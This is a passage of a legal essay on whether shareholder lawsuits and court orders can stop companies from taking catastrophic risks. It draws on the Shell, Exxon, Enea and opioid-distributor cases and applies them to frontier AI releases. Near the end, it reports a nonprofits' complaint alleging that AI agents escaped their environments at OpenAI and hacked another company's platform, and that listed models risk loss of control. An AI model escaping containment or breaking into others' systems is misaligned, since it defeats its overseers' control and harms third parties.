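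He therefore did not have to decide what would happen if an English board openly refused to obey a court. Such a refusal could expose the company to penalties and damage its reputation. A shareholder could argue that no reasonable director would risk that, but the claim would still depend on the harm to the company.

### The lawsuits against Exxon's directors

Shareholders of the oil company Exxon Mobil also brought derivative claims over climate change, but their complaint was more familiar. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *In re Exxon Mobil Corp. Derivative Litigation*, the first two complaints filed in a federal court in Texas in 2019 accused Exxon of intentionally misleading the public about climate change and its effect on the company's reserves and prospects. The plaintiffs wanted the directors and senior officers to compensate Exxon. Other shareholders sued in New Jersey,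 where Exxon is incorporated, but a judge moved their case to Texas in September 2020, according to the database.

Some of the shareholders had first asked the board to act. Between November 2016 and July 2017 they demanded an investigation of four allegations:

- Exxon had overstated its reserves, because climate regulation would leave some of its oil and gas in the ground.
- It had told investors that it used higher estimates of future carbon costs in its planning than it really did.
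- It had failed to warn investors that it would have to remove some reserves from its books.
- It had failed to write down the value of gas assets in the Rocky Mountains.

ExxonMobil's *Nominal Defendant's and Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Brief in Support* (2021) describes the board's response. The board appointed three outside directors, who hired the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett. The lawyers reviewed more than 1.25 million pages, interviewed 25 people and worked for over 5,000 hours. In a 275-page report, they found no merit in the allegations. In January 2020 the board, ten of whose eleven members were outside directors, voted unanimously not to sue. Exxon argued that New Jersey law required the court to dismiss the case because an independent board had decided in good faith, after a reasonable inquiry, that the lawsuit was not in the company's interests.

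In the Shell case, the judge deferred to the directors' business strategy. Exxon asked the court to defer to its board's decision not to sue, so that the judge would examine the quality of the board's inquiry rather than decide whether Exxon had misled anyone. This defence is powerful for any company that can afford a thorough inquiry.

The Exxon inquiry also shows why shareholders might distrust such an inquiry. It concentrated on the years 2010 to 2017 and included the board's own oversight. Of the three directors in charge, one had been on the board since 2009 and another since 2012. ExxonMobil stressed that none of the three had worked for the company or done business with it. That is evidence that they were independent of management, but two of them were still in the awkward position of judging a board on which they had sat.

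In August 2021 the court denied a shareholder's request for documents and testimony about the board's refusal to sue, but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. Exxon moved to dismiss the following month. The Climate Litigation Database's last entry for the case is Exxon's reply brief of 29 October 2021, and it lists no ruling on the motion.

In a related case that reached a verdict, a Pennsylvania pension fund sued Exxon and three former executives in 2016 to recover investors' own losses. The fund alleged false statements, including some about how Exxon accounted for the costs of climate change, according to Paul, Weiss (2026), a law firm that defended the company. The judge narrowed the case in 2023. On 14 May 2026 a jury found that the investors had failed to prove misrepresentations about Exxon's Canadian oil holdings or its Rocky Mountain gas operations, according to Bloomberg Law's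 *ExxonMobil Wins at Securities Trial Over Downturn Accounting* (2026). The judge later denied a new trial, according to King & Spalding's *K&S Obtains Complete Defense Verdict on Behalf of Exxon* (2026), a notice from another of Exxon's law firms.

The verdict did not decide the derivative claims, but it undermined part of them. Two of the shareholders' allegations were about similar accounting questions. In their first complaints, the shareholders also wanted the executives to contribute to any damages in the investors' case, and the jury awarded none. Neither the shareholders nor the investors asked a court to decide whether Exxon should produce less oil. An AI company's shareholders could likewise sue over false statements about safety, and a judge could decide whether a statement was true without deciding how much danger the public should accept. Such a lawsuit would give a company a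 reason to be honest about a dangerous model, but it would not stop the company from releasing it.

### Why courts defer

The general argument for deference has four premises:

1. Judges know less about running a business than directors do.
2. Judges often see a decision only after it has gone wrong, when a sensible risk can look reckless.
3. Shareholders who dislike the directors' decisions can replace them.
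4. Directors who fear being sued will refuse risks that are worth taking.

If all four are true, shareholders as a group are better off when courts leave honest business decisions alone. They will lose money on some bad decisions, but they accepted that risk when they bought the shares, and they can usually limit it by owning shares in other companies. People who would die in a disaster never agreed to bear the risk, which weakens each premise, although defenders of deference have a reply in every case.

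A director's expertise in running a software business does not include knowing how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon. The board will have to ask specialists, and a judge can hear from them too, as judges do in cases about surgery or collapsed buildings. Directors also have no special skill in deciding how much danger strangers should have to accept.

A defender of deference could reply that surgeons and engineers have established professional standards, which a judge can apply. There is much less agreement about the risks of advanced AI, so a judge would have to choose between rival forecasts. The hearing would also concentrate on one danger, whereas the board has to consider the whole company. This is a good reason not to let judges decide how much risk is acceptable, but a weaker one for refusing to ask whether the board obtained and read a competent risk assessment,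 since answering that question takes much less technical knowledge.

A court looking back at a loss can reasonably worry about hindsight, as Holland did in *Stone v. Ritter*. But hindsight cannot bias a judge who considers an AI release before it happens, and ClientEarth's claim was mostly about the future. If a disaster would be irreversible, waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late to prevent it.

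Hindsight can also make directors look wiser than they were. Suppose a company releases ten models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company will probably avoid a catastrophe, and its directors could then point to a perfect safety record, even though they had accepted about a 9.6% chance of at least one.

Defenders of deference can answer that removing hindsight makes the problem of expertise worse. Before a release, a judge has only predictions, and frightening predictions are often wrong. If courts stopped every release that some credible expert opposed, they would stop many harmless ones. How much this matters depends on the harm each mistake would do. A company can usually recover from a six-month delay. Delay can also lead to deaths if the model would have helped researchers develop a medicine sooner, so a court could not assume that delay is harmless.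 Even so, when a release could kill millions, wrongly allowing it risks a much greater loss than wrongly delaying it, and one that nobody can undo.

### Votes, other lawsuits and the fear of liability

Trower thought that shareholders who disapproved of the directors' conduct should say so by voting, and most of Shell's voting shareholders had supported its climate strategy. Voting can change a board, as it did when Exxon's shareholders elected new directors after a campaign for more environmentally minded ones. But in October 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission published a report on the Exxon campaign, warning that institutions which join forces to influence companies may face additional scrutiny, according to Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*.

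In 2024 Exxon sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, over their shareholder proposal on climate, and continued the lawsuit after they withdrew the proposal. Exxon complained that the investors were asking it to change its everyday business by altering or eliminating some of its products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Case Dismissal Leaves Path for More Suits to Toss ESG Bids*. The court later dismissed the case. California's public employees' pension fund, the largest in the country, opposed the re-election of Exxon's directors because of the lawsuit, but ESG Dive reported that the directors won an average of about 95% of the vote.

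Shareholder votes protect outsiders even less, because outsiders cannot vote and shareholders may profit from the danger. In the earlier example of a $50 billion company, shareholders who cared only about the value of their shares would re-elect the board that approved the release. They might also have no chance to vote until after the release.

The usual reply is that outsiders should rely on other law. They can sue the company, and governments can regulate or prosecute it. Climate lawsuits give this reply some support. Yoder (2026) reported in *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'* that scores of cases were moving slowly towards trial. One is a claim by the family of Juliana Leon, who died in a heat wave in Washington State in 2021. According to Law360's *Exxon, Chevron Can't Exit Climate Suit Over Wash. Heat Death*, a state judge ruled in July 2026 that Exxon,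 Chevron and other companies must face the lawsuit, and rejected their argument that the family was trying to regulate global emissions.

Other judges have been less receptive. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Court Dismisses State Climate Lawsuit Against Exxon* (2025) reports that Judge Douglas Hurd dismissed New Jersey's case against several oil companies. The state had accused them of deceiving the public, but Hurd thought the case was really about emissions that cross borders, for which state courts cannot assign liability. Leon's family is also suing over a death that has already happened, and after an AI disaster the company might be unable to pay its victims. The reply works best where a regulator can stop the company before it causes harm.

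Probably the best argument for deference in ordinary business is that fear of liability would make directors too cautious. Suppose a project is equally likely to earn a company $300 million or lose it $100 million. On average it earns $100 million, so investors with many other holdings would want the company to try it. A director who owns 0.1% of the shares would gain $300,000 if it succeeded, but if it failed and a court could make her pay for the loss, she might face a claim for $100 million. She would be sensible to vote against the project even though it is good for the shareholders.

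That argument assumes that shareholders bear the losses as well as receive the gains. When outsiders bear most of the loss, a company already has a reason to take too many risks, and some fear of a lawsuit could lead its directors to better decisions. A court can also avoid much of the problem by making orders about future conduct, which would not cost the directors their savings. ClientEarth did not ask Shell's directors for damages.

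Defenders of deference can reply that even a lawsuit with no claim for damages is expensive and distracting. Exxon's inquiry alone took three years. Lawsuits might also do the most harm to companies that investigate dangers honestly, because their documents would contain the best evidence against them. And delaying a careful AI developer might let a less careful one get ahead. These are serious drawbacks, but they are better reasons to allow only well-supported claims about very grave dangers than to refuse all claims.

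Less deference alone would not protect the public, however, because English directors would still owe their duties to the company. A judge who ignored the directors' views and applied section 172 to the $50 billion example might well approve the release.

Deference matters more when the directors have misjudged a danger to the company itself. Suppose they honestly put the chance of disaster at 1%, but the best evidence suggests 20%. The company's expected loss is then up to $10 billion, twice what it hopes to earn. A judge free to decide the question afresh would stop the release for the company's sake, which would also protect the public. But under the test in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, the shareholder would have to show that no reasonable board could have relied on the lower figure.

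## Who may sue, and what a court can order before harm occurs

Damages cannot bring back people who die in a disaster, so a shareholder who wants to prevent one needs a court order before the company acts. ClientEarth asked for orders against Shell's directors rather than damages. Mr Justice Trower found no prima facie case that the directors had breached their duties, but he also refused permission to continue the claim for reasons unrelated to the quality of Shell's climate strategy. He doubted ClientEarth's motives, gave weight to other shareholders' support for the board, and thought the orders were either unworkable or pointless. A shareholder with much better evidence, suing over the planned release of a dangerous AI model, would have to overcome the same objections.

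### The shareholder's motive

Section 263 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a judge to consider whether the shareholder is acting in good faith. Shell argued that ClientEarth was using the lawsuit to publicise and advance its own policies. ClientEarth replied that it believed the claim served the long-term interests of Shell, its shareholders and its employees.

Trower accepted that this belief was sincere but held that sincerity was not enough. He applied a "but for" test, under which a claim is not in good faith if the shareholder's main purpose is something other than benefiting the company and the shareholder would not have sued without that purpose. The test allows for mixed motives. In *Iesini v Westrip Holdings*, Lewison J found that the claimants mainly wanted to benefit the company, so their other purpose did not defeat the claim.

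ClientEarth owned only 27 Shell shares, worth roughly £600, and the lawsuit would be exceptionally expensive and time-consuming. Trower drew a "very clear inference" from this that ClientEarth's real interest was not Shell's success. He thought ClientEarth had not produced enough evidence to rebut the inference.

The numbers partly support him. Shell had about 7.2 billion shares, so if the lawsuit had made the company £10 billion more valuable, ClientEarth's shares would have gained about £38. But even an investor with £1 million in Shell shares would have gained only about £60,000, probably much less than the cost of the case. Hardly anyone has a purely financial reason to pay for a lawsuit like this, so a small shareholding is weak evidence of an improper motive. The stronger evidence against ClientEarth was that it exists to campaign on the environment.

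A sound claim would benefit the company whoever brought it, so it is not obvious that motive should matter. The best reason for the test is that a shareholder who brings a derivative claim controls a lawsuit that belongs to the company. A campaigner might reject a settlement that was good for the company because it did nothing for the cause.

A charity that owned a few shares in an English AI company would face the same suspicion that it was suing for a purpose other than the company's success. A pension fund with a large stake would be a better claimant, especially if its records showed that it feared for the value of that stake. So would an employee with most of her savings in the company's shares. A fund that sued mainly to protect its investments in other companies might have more difficulty, because it too would be suing for another purpose.

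### Minimum shareholdings

English law sets no minimum shareholding for a derivative claim, although a very small holding can count against the claimant, as it did for ClientEarth. Delaware has no statutory minimum for ordinary companies either, but the shareholder must have owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong. These rules apply to Alphabet, and to Anthropic and OpenAI when a shareholder brings an ordinary oversight claim. A claim that Anthropic's or OpenAI's directors failed to balance interests requires the minimum stake that Delaware sets for public benefit corporations.

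Texas lets companies bar small shareholders from bringing derivative claims. Under Senate Bill 29, which became law in May 2025, a Texas company with listed shares can set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for anyone bringing such a claim. Tesla, which develops AI for cars and robots, adopted the 3% minimum within days. The company was then worth about $1 trillion, so a claimant needed roughly $30 billion in shares, a stake that only a few of the world's largest investors hold in any company.

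The law matters for frontier AI because SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas company. If a listed SpaceX adopted the full 3% minimum shareholding, a charity could not bring a derivative claim over a dangerous model, regardless of its evidence or motives. Small shareholders might combine their shares, but assembling $30 billion worth in time would be nearly impossible if the model were due for release next month. Large index funds could meet the requirement alone, but they seldom sue the companies they invest in.

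A minimum shareholding requirement keeps out people who buy a few shares in order to sue, but it also blocks claims that would benefit the company. The required percentage is unrelated to how dangerous the company's conduct is.

### What the other shareholders wanted

The judge must also have particular regard to the views of shareholders with no personal interest in the matter. Shell's strategy won 88.4% of the votes cast at the company's 2021 annual meeting. At the 2022 meeting, 80% supported the progress report on the strategy, and Trower heard that support was similar in 2023.

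Shareholders with 12.2 million shares, about 0.17% of the company, supported ClientEarth's lawsuit. Others with 12.5 million shares wrote that they agreed with its arguments. Together, the two groups held about a third of 1% of the company. Almost all the letters supporting the claim came from members of one climate investment initiative and seemed to follow a common template.

ClientEarth could also point to resolutions from the activist group Follow This, which received 30.47% of the votes in 2021 and 20.29% in 2022. Trower took these votes as a sign that a substantial minority wanted more information about the strategy, not that they wanted to sue the directors.

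He was right that voting for a resolution is different from supporting a lawsuit. But this also weakens Shell's evidence, because investors who voted for its strategy were not necessarily against a lawsuit over it. They might have thought the strategy inadequate but better than none. Still, with four-fifths of the votes cast for the board and holders of only 0.17% of the shares supporting the claim, it is hard to argue that the shareholders wanted the litigation.

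An AI company's shareholders will probably not vote on whether to release a particular model, so a judge may have much less evidence of their views. If they do vote, a founder who sits on the board may control many of the votes. The judge should give those votes less weight because of the founder's personal interest, but that would not help a claimant if the other shareholders also expected to profit from the release.

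### The orders ClientEarth wanted

ClientEarth asked the court to declare that the directors had breached their duties. It also asked for an injunction requiring them to adopt and implement a strategy for managing climate risk "in compliance with their statutory duties", and to comply immediately with the Dutch court's order to cut emissions.

Trower considered these orders at the permission stage because there is little point in continuing a claim if no court would grant what the claimant wants. He relied on a 1997 decision in which the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket company keep a shop open, even though the lease required it. A court will not order someone to run a business if the judge would have to keep settling arguments about whether they were running it properly.

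The injunction ClientEarth sought would have caused many disputes over compliance. If the board had adopted a new strategy that ClientEarth still thought too weak, the parties would have had to return to court for a ruling on whether it complied with the directors' duties. Trower held that the injunction was too imprecise, and that for this reason alone a court would be most unlikely to grant it. He added that constant disputes of this kind might do Shell the sort of harm that ClientEarth said it wanted to prevent.

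ClientEarth suggested that the court could work out the wording of the order after a trial, once it knew which duties the directors had breached. Trower disagreed. He thought that a shareholder who wants to make a company run its business in a way the directors might not choose must describe the order precisely from the start. This is hard for someone who has not seen the company's documents, but it lets the judge assess how far the order would intrude on the directors' decisions.

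The declaration was precise enough, since it would only have recorded that the directors had breached their duties. But Trower could not see what legitimate purpose it would serve. He wrote that courts do not exist to express views with no legal effect about directors' conduct, and that shareholders who want to criticise the board can do so by voting.

He may have underestimated the effect of a declaration. Directors who know that a court considers their conduct unlawful have a strong reason to change it, and investors and regulators would notice too. But a declaration alone would not have required Shell to do anything, so its effect would have depended on how they reacted.

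### Two orders for an AI company

Better drafting can solve some of these problems. Suppose a shareholder asks for one of two orders against the directors of an English AI company:

- **Order A:** "The directors must manage the risks of the company's AI models properly."
- **Order B:** "The company must not release model X before an independent laboratory has completed test Y and sent the results to the board."

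| Objection | Order A | Order B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A judge could not tell whether the company had obeyed | Yes | No, if the order defines the model, the test and "release" |
| The court would have to supervise the business | Yes, indefinitely | Very little, and only until the laboratory finishes |
| The shareholder must still prove a breach of duty | Yes | Yes |
| A director seeking the company's success would not continue the claim | Very likely | Likely, unless the release threatens the company |
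| The shareholder may have an ulterior purpose | Yes | Yes |

Order A has the same defect as ClientEarth's injunction. Competent people disagree about what proper management of AI risk requires, and the judge would have to settle each disagreement. Order B names one act and one condition. It also forbids that act instead of requiring the directors to run the business in a certain way, so the court has much less to supervise.

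Order B would still need careful drafting, because the company might offer the model to a few chosen customers and deny that this was a release, or change the model slightly and rename it. The order should therefore cover later versions and every kind of access outside the company. It should also name the laboratory and describe the test. The order would do nothing about dangers that arise inside the company, such as thieves copying the model.

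Order B also has a more serious gap, because it requires only that the test take place. The board could receive terrible results and release the model anyway. The shareholder could ask for an order that forbids release unless the model passes. But then someone would have to decide what counts as passing, and a judge who chose the acceptable level of danger would be making the kind of decision that courts leave to directors.

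A precise order is therefore easier to enforce, but the directors may have had no duty to do what it requires. The shareholder would have the best chance if almost every competent developer ran test Y before a release, the test cost little compared with the possible loss, and the board had no good reason to skip it. The judge could then make the order without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

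### Getting an order in time

ClientEarth started its claim in February 2023, according to *Heavy duties* (2023), a note on the case by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The court gave its final refusal in July, so the permission stage alone took more than five months. An AI company could test and release a model in that time.

England's court rules allow a shareholder to apply for an urgent temporary order before obtaining permission. The judge would normally ask whether there was a serious issue to try, whether damages could make up for the harm, and who would suffer more if the decision turned out to be wrong. A risk of irreversible harm is a strong reason to grant the order. But the claim belongs to the company, so the shareholder would have to focus on the danger to the company.

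The shareholder would also usually have to promise to pay for any losses the order caused if it later proved unjustified. If a six-month delay would cost the AI company $500 million, a charity could not credibly promise to pay that much. A court can excuse a claimant from the promise, but it would need a good reason to leave the company with the loss.

In Delaware, the Court of Chancery can hear urgent disputes within weeks and stop a transaction before trial. Even if a company's charter protects directors from damages for carelessness, the court can still order them to act. In theory, then, a shareholder could obtain an order by showing gross negligence, without proving bad faith.

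Demand futility makes it difficult for a shareholder to sue to stop an AI release, because a board accused only of carelessness can usually keep control over whether the company sues. The shareholder could first ask the board to stop the release, but the board could delay its answer and then refuse. Unless the directors have a conflict of interest, the shareholder would probably need evidence of bad faith even to ask a court for an order about the company's future conduct.

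### A Polish coal plant

ClientEarth had more success in Poland, where it challenged a single decision. It owned shares in Enea, an energy company that planned to build a €1.2 billion coal-fired power plant, Ostrołęka C, with another company, Energa. ClientEarth warned Enea's board that the plant would harm the company and its shareholders. After the shareholders approved the project, ClientEarth sued Enea in October 2018, asking a court in Poznań to annul their resolution, according to Climate Case Chart's *ClientEarth v Enea*.

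The court held on 1 August 2019 that the resolution was invalid, just over nine months after ClientEarth sued. According to ClientEarth's *Court win in world-first climate risk case* (2019), the project still lacked more than 3 billion złoty in financing, so the ruling was not its only problem. The companies dropped their plans for coal at the site in 2020.

In Poland, ClientEarth sued Enea over a shareholder resolution rather than bringing a derivative claim against its directors on the company's behalf. The court annulled the resolution, which removed the approval for construction, so it did not have to write or supervise a new energy strategy. The ruling did not establish that Enea's directors had breached their duties.

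Shareholders' support for Shell's strategy was evidence against ClientEarth in the English case, whereas in Poland ClientEarth was challenging the shareholders' vote itself. Poland's government used its controlling stake in Enea to push the approval through, according to environmentsee.eu's *Polish court overrules Enea coal plant scheme*.

Enea later sued former directors for damages over the investment. The defendants also include the companies that insured its directors and officers, according to ClientEarth. Because the claim belonged to Enea, no shareholder had to persuade a court to let them sue on its behalf. A new board can therefore bring a lawsuit that the old board would never have brought, although usually only after the money has been lost.

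The Polish case would help AI shareholders only if there were a comparable decision for a court to annul. Boards and executives normally approve AI releases without asking shareholders. But a company could put a rule in its constitution that forbids releasing certain models before specified tests. The *Companies Act 2006* preserves a shareholder's right to ask a court to stop directors from exceeding their powers. A shareholder in an English AI company might use that right to enforce the rule without a derivative claim, although not if the company had already contracted to supply the model. The founders or shareholders would have to adopt the rule before the dispute began.

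### A duty to the public in the Netherlands

The Dutch order that ClientEarth wanted Shell to obey came from a lawsuit by people outside the company. The environmental group Milieudefensie and six other organisations sued Shell in 2018. They argued that Shell owed the public a duty of care, so they did not have to show any harm to the company or explain why they owned its shares.

The District Court in The Hague agreed in May 2021 and ordered the 45% cut. Shell had to start complying while it appealed. In November 2024 the Court of Appeal overturned the order. According to *No reduction order for Shell on appeal*, a summary by the law firm Stibbe, the court accepted that human rights and an unwritten standard of care obliged Shell to reduce its emissions. But it held that it could not determine the percentage, as Milieudefensie acknowledges in its summary.

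If Trower had ordered Shell to comply immediately with the Dutch order, the English injunction would have enforced a target that the Dutch courts abandoned 16 months later.

At a Supreme Court hearing on 22 May 2026, Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the Court of Appeal had been inconsistent because it had used a broad legal standard to decide that Shell had a duty, but had then looked only for scientific consensus on a specific percentage for a company like Shell. He called the existence of a duty and its content "two sides of the same normative coin" (Milieudefensie, 2026). Shell argued that lawmakers, not courts, should have the power to set limits on a company (Insurance Journal, *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions*, 2026).

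Cox has a point, because a duty to cut emissions by an unknown amount is very hard to enforce. But experts could not agree on a figure for Shell, so a judge who picked 45% would be making policy. A court might instead order the lowest cut that any credible expert proposed, since all of them would agree that at least that much was necessary. This would make the duty enforceable without requiring the judge to choose between experts, although the cut might be too small to matter.

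A court could face the same problem with AI. It might hold that a developer owes the public a duty not to release very dangerous models, then find no accepted measure for deciding which models are too dangerous. The court could avoid some of this difficulty by ordering the developer to carry out a recognised test before release.

According to Shell, the Supreme Court will decide whether the Court of Appeal applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt (2026), in *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, expected an independent adviser's opinion to the court in late 2026 or early 2027 and a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. By then the case will have lasted about nine years.

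Milieudefensie brought a second lawsuit in Amsterdam in spring 2026. The Court of Appeal had remarked that investment in new oil and gas fields might conflict with Shell's duties. Roessingh and colleagues explain that Milieudefensie wants a court to stop Shell from producing from, or selling, fields in which it made its final investment decision after 1 January 2022. A judge could check compliance with the ban field by field. Like Order B, the ban would replace a general target with specific things the company must not do.

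### The lawsuit against AI developers

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits asked a California court to stop the development of the most advanced AI models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits are not suing on the companies' behalf, so they do not have to own shares or show demand futility.

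They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The complaint names five practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems build better versions of themselves;
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
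- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers may lose control of.

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or enjoyment of its rights, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports the nonprofits' claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. That argument has a reasonable chance of succeeding, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet the requirement by spending its resources to counter an unfair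 practice, provided it was not simply spending money on the lawsuit.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this for days. It also quotes warnings from the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%.

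Proof of past hacking would be stronger evidence than a forecast, and could support an order against deploying systems that hack other people's computers. It is a weaker reason to stop all development. Amodei's estimate shows that he takes the danger seriously, but it concerns the future of AI as a whole, not the chance that a particular model will cause a disaster.

The orders would also need revision. According to Swenson, the nonprofits want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. A complete ban is easier to supervise than Order A, but it would cover many harmless models. To ban only systems that pose catastrophic risks, the court would have to decide which systems those are.

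In one respect, the lawsuit is better suited to preventing a catastrophe than a derivative claim. An order in a derivative claim would bind only one company, so its competitors could go ahead. An order against all five defendants would remove much of that problem, but developers abroad could still go ahead.

No defendant had filed a response by 13 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

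State governments are also seeking court orders against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it had misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October, seeking to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. The order Florida requested would be easier to enforce if it named the overseer and defined the overseer's powers. The order the other states requested would leave a judge to decide what human values are and whether a model is aligned with them.

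Florida's motion was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal. After the state filed it, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing does not prove that the motion caused the pause.

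## Knowingly breaking the law: the opioid claim against AmerisourceBergen's directors

AmerisourceBergen's shareholders got much further than ClientEarth because they could name a law that the company had allegedly broken. They argued that the law required the company to watch for suspicious opioid orders, and that its directors knew it was failing to do so. Selling prescription opioids is legal, and the shareholders did not ask a court to decide that it was too dangerous. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to continue in 2023. The parties settled for $111.25 million in 2025, before any trial, so no court found the directors liable.

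AmerisourceBergen buys medicines from manufacturers and sells them to pharmacies. In the late 1990s manufacturers began promoting new long-acting opioids as a safe treatment for pain, and doctors prescribed far more of them. Opioid sales nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2014, according to Laster, who heard the shareholders' case in the Court of Chancery. Almost 218,000 Americans died of overdoses related to prescription opioids between 1999 and 2017.

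### The duty to stop suspicious orders

Since 1970 the Controlled Substances Act has governed the companies, pharmacies and doctors that handle prescription opioids in the United States. Each must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and manufacturers and distributors may sell only to others who have registered. Judge Keenan (2025), in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, described this as a closed system for preventing "diversion", the movement of legal drugs into illegal use. A distributor has three main duties:

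1. It must run a system that detects suspicious orders, including orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from the normal pattern.
2. It must report suspicious orders to the DEA.
3. It must not ship a suspicious order unless it has investigated and concluded that diversion is unlikely.

A distributor that fails in these duties can lose its licence. But the law does not say how many pills a town should receive, and the DEA has not given distributors a formula for setting the limits above which they should examine an order. The law also requires only substantial compliance, so a distributor can miss some suspicious orders without breaking it. A judge still has to decide how many misses are too many, but that question is narrower than whether an oil company has a sensible strategy, and the judge can answer it by comparing the distributor's records with a written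 rule.

In 2007 the DEA suspended the licence of one of AmerisourceBergen's distribution centres in Florida, alleging poor controls. The company agreed to set up a new monitoring programme and got the licence back two months later. In the same year it bought Bellco, a distributor that sold mainly to independent pharmacies around New York and had also been in trouble with the DEA. Justice Traynor, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in the shareholders' case, noted that Bellco's violations helped AmerisourceBergen cut the price from $235 million to $190 million.

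From 2010 the company tried to win more business from independent pharmacies, which could not bargain as hard over prices as the big chains. These pharmacies also had fewer resources for checking orders and could more easily become "pill mills", which supply opioids for questionable purposes. In 2013 the company planned an alliance with the Walgreens chain that it expected to increase its orders for controlled substances by 213%. Management proposed to expand the two teams that dealt with diversion by 44%, from nine people to 13.

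All these facts come from the shareholders' complaint and from company documents. The Delaware courts had to assume that the complaint's specific allegations were true, and no trial tested them.

### The 2015 monitoring programme

Under the programme it adopted in 2007, AmerisourceBergen flagged orders for review if they exceeded a fixed limit. In March 2015 two managers presented a revised programme to the board's audit committee, and it took effect after the full board met the next day. The revised programme kept the fixed limit and added a second test, which compared an order with the customer's purchases over the previous 12 months. The company now flagged only orders that failed both tests.

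Suppose the fixed limit for a small pharmacy is 10,000 pills a month, and the pharmacy has ordered 30,000 every month for a year. Its next order for 30,000 is far over the limit but matches its usual pattern, so the company does not flag it. A pharmacy that had been supplying addicts all year could therefore escape review by keeping its orders the same. The federal rule treats unusual size and departure from the normal pattern as separate reasons for suspicion, so a programme that requires both before flagging an order is hard to reconcile with it.

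The second test also had a legitimate use. A pharmacy beside a cancer hospital may have good reasons to order a large quantity of opioids every month, and comparing its orders with its own history would spare the staff many false alarms. David May, one of the two managers who presented the programme, had worked for the DEA for 30 years.

Laster's judgment states how many orders the company received, flagged and reported each year. The last column below shows reported orders divided by flagged orders.

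| Year | Orders placed | Orders flagged | Orders reported to the DEA | Share of flagged orders reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 13,580,197 | 60,499 | 24,103 | 39.8% |
| 2014 | 20,777,594 | 78,707 | 14,003 | 17.8% |
| 2015 | 22,560,562 | 83,407 | 1,892 | 2.3% |
| 2016 | 24,067,791 | 48,888 | 139 | 0.3% |
| 2017 | 24,319,706 | 87,224 | 176 | 0.2% |
| 2018 | 26,520,195 | 75,431 | 489 | 0.6% |
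| 2019 | 27,030,389 | 66,009 | 1,091 | 1.7% |

In 2014 the company reported about one order in 1,500. Two years later, during a worsening epidemic, it reported one in 173,000.

The new double test, which the shareholders blamed, cannot explain most of the fall in reports. In 2015 the company flagged 6% more orders than the year before but reported 86% fewer. Between 2014 and 2016 the share of all orders it flagged roughly halved, while the share of flagged orders it reported fell by a factor of about 60. Most of the change therefore happened after flagging, when employees examined the orders and decided which were suspicious.

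That helps the directors a little, because the test they had approved was not the main cause. But it reflects poorly on the company, whose staff in 2016 cleared 99.7% of the orders that its own system had flagged. In August 2015 the company hired FTI Consulting to examine how employees investigated flagged orders. FTI found too few resources, no formal training, inconsistent policies and poor communication. The complaint alleged that the company changed nothing in response.

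A comparison with competitors makes an innocent explanation less likely. According to a Senate report that Laster cites, AmerisourceBergen shipped about 650 million doses of opioids to Missouri between 2012 and 2017 and reported 224 suspicious orders there. McKesson reported 75 times as many on similar volumes, and Cardinal Health reported 23 times as many as AmerisourceBergen on half the volume. These competitors might have reported too much, and the law set no correct rate. Still, a board that saw these figures had good reason to ask why its company reported so few suspicious orders.

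### What the directors knew

To win, the shareholders had to show what the directors knew, and they began by demanding the company's internal records. AmerisourceBergen resisted for two years and lost both at trial and on appeal. Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, one of the shareholders' law firms, says the complaint drew on thousands of pages of documents obtained through the demand. ClientEarth had no comparable documents when it applied for permission to sue Shell's directors.

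The shareholders filed their complaint on 30 December 2021 without first asking the board to sue, so they had to show demand futility. They relied entirely on the directors' own risk of liability, which they had to show for only five of the ten directors then in office. Nine of the ten had served since 2015 or earlier, so a claim about those years threatened almost the whole board.

Their first theory was a red-flags claim, that the directors had seen signs of law-breaking and consciously done nothing. The complaint listed over seventy subpoenas, settlements, lawsuits, congressional reports and analyses of regulatory risk. Among them were:

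- a $16 million settlement with West Virginia, which the audit committee heard about in January 2017;
- a request for documents from the attorneys general of 41 states later that year;
- the Senate report on Missouri in July 2018;
- a House of Representatives report in December 2018, which found that the company had reported only three suspicious orders in West Virginia in 2016, compared with 792 in 2013;
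- a legal update in May 2019, by which time the company faced about 1,800 federal lawsuits and more than 270 in state courts.

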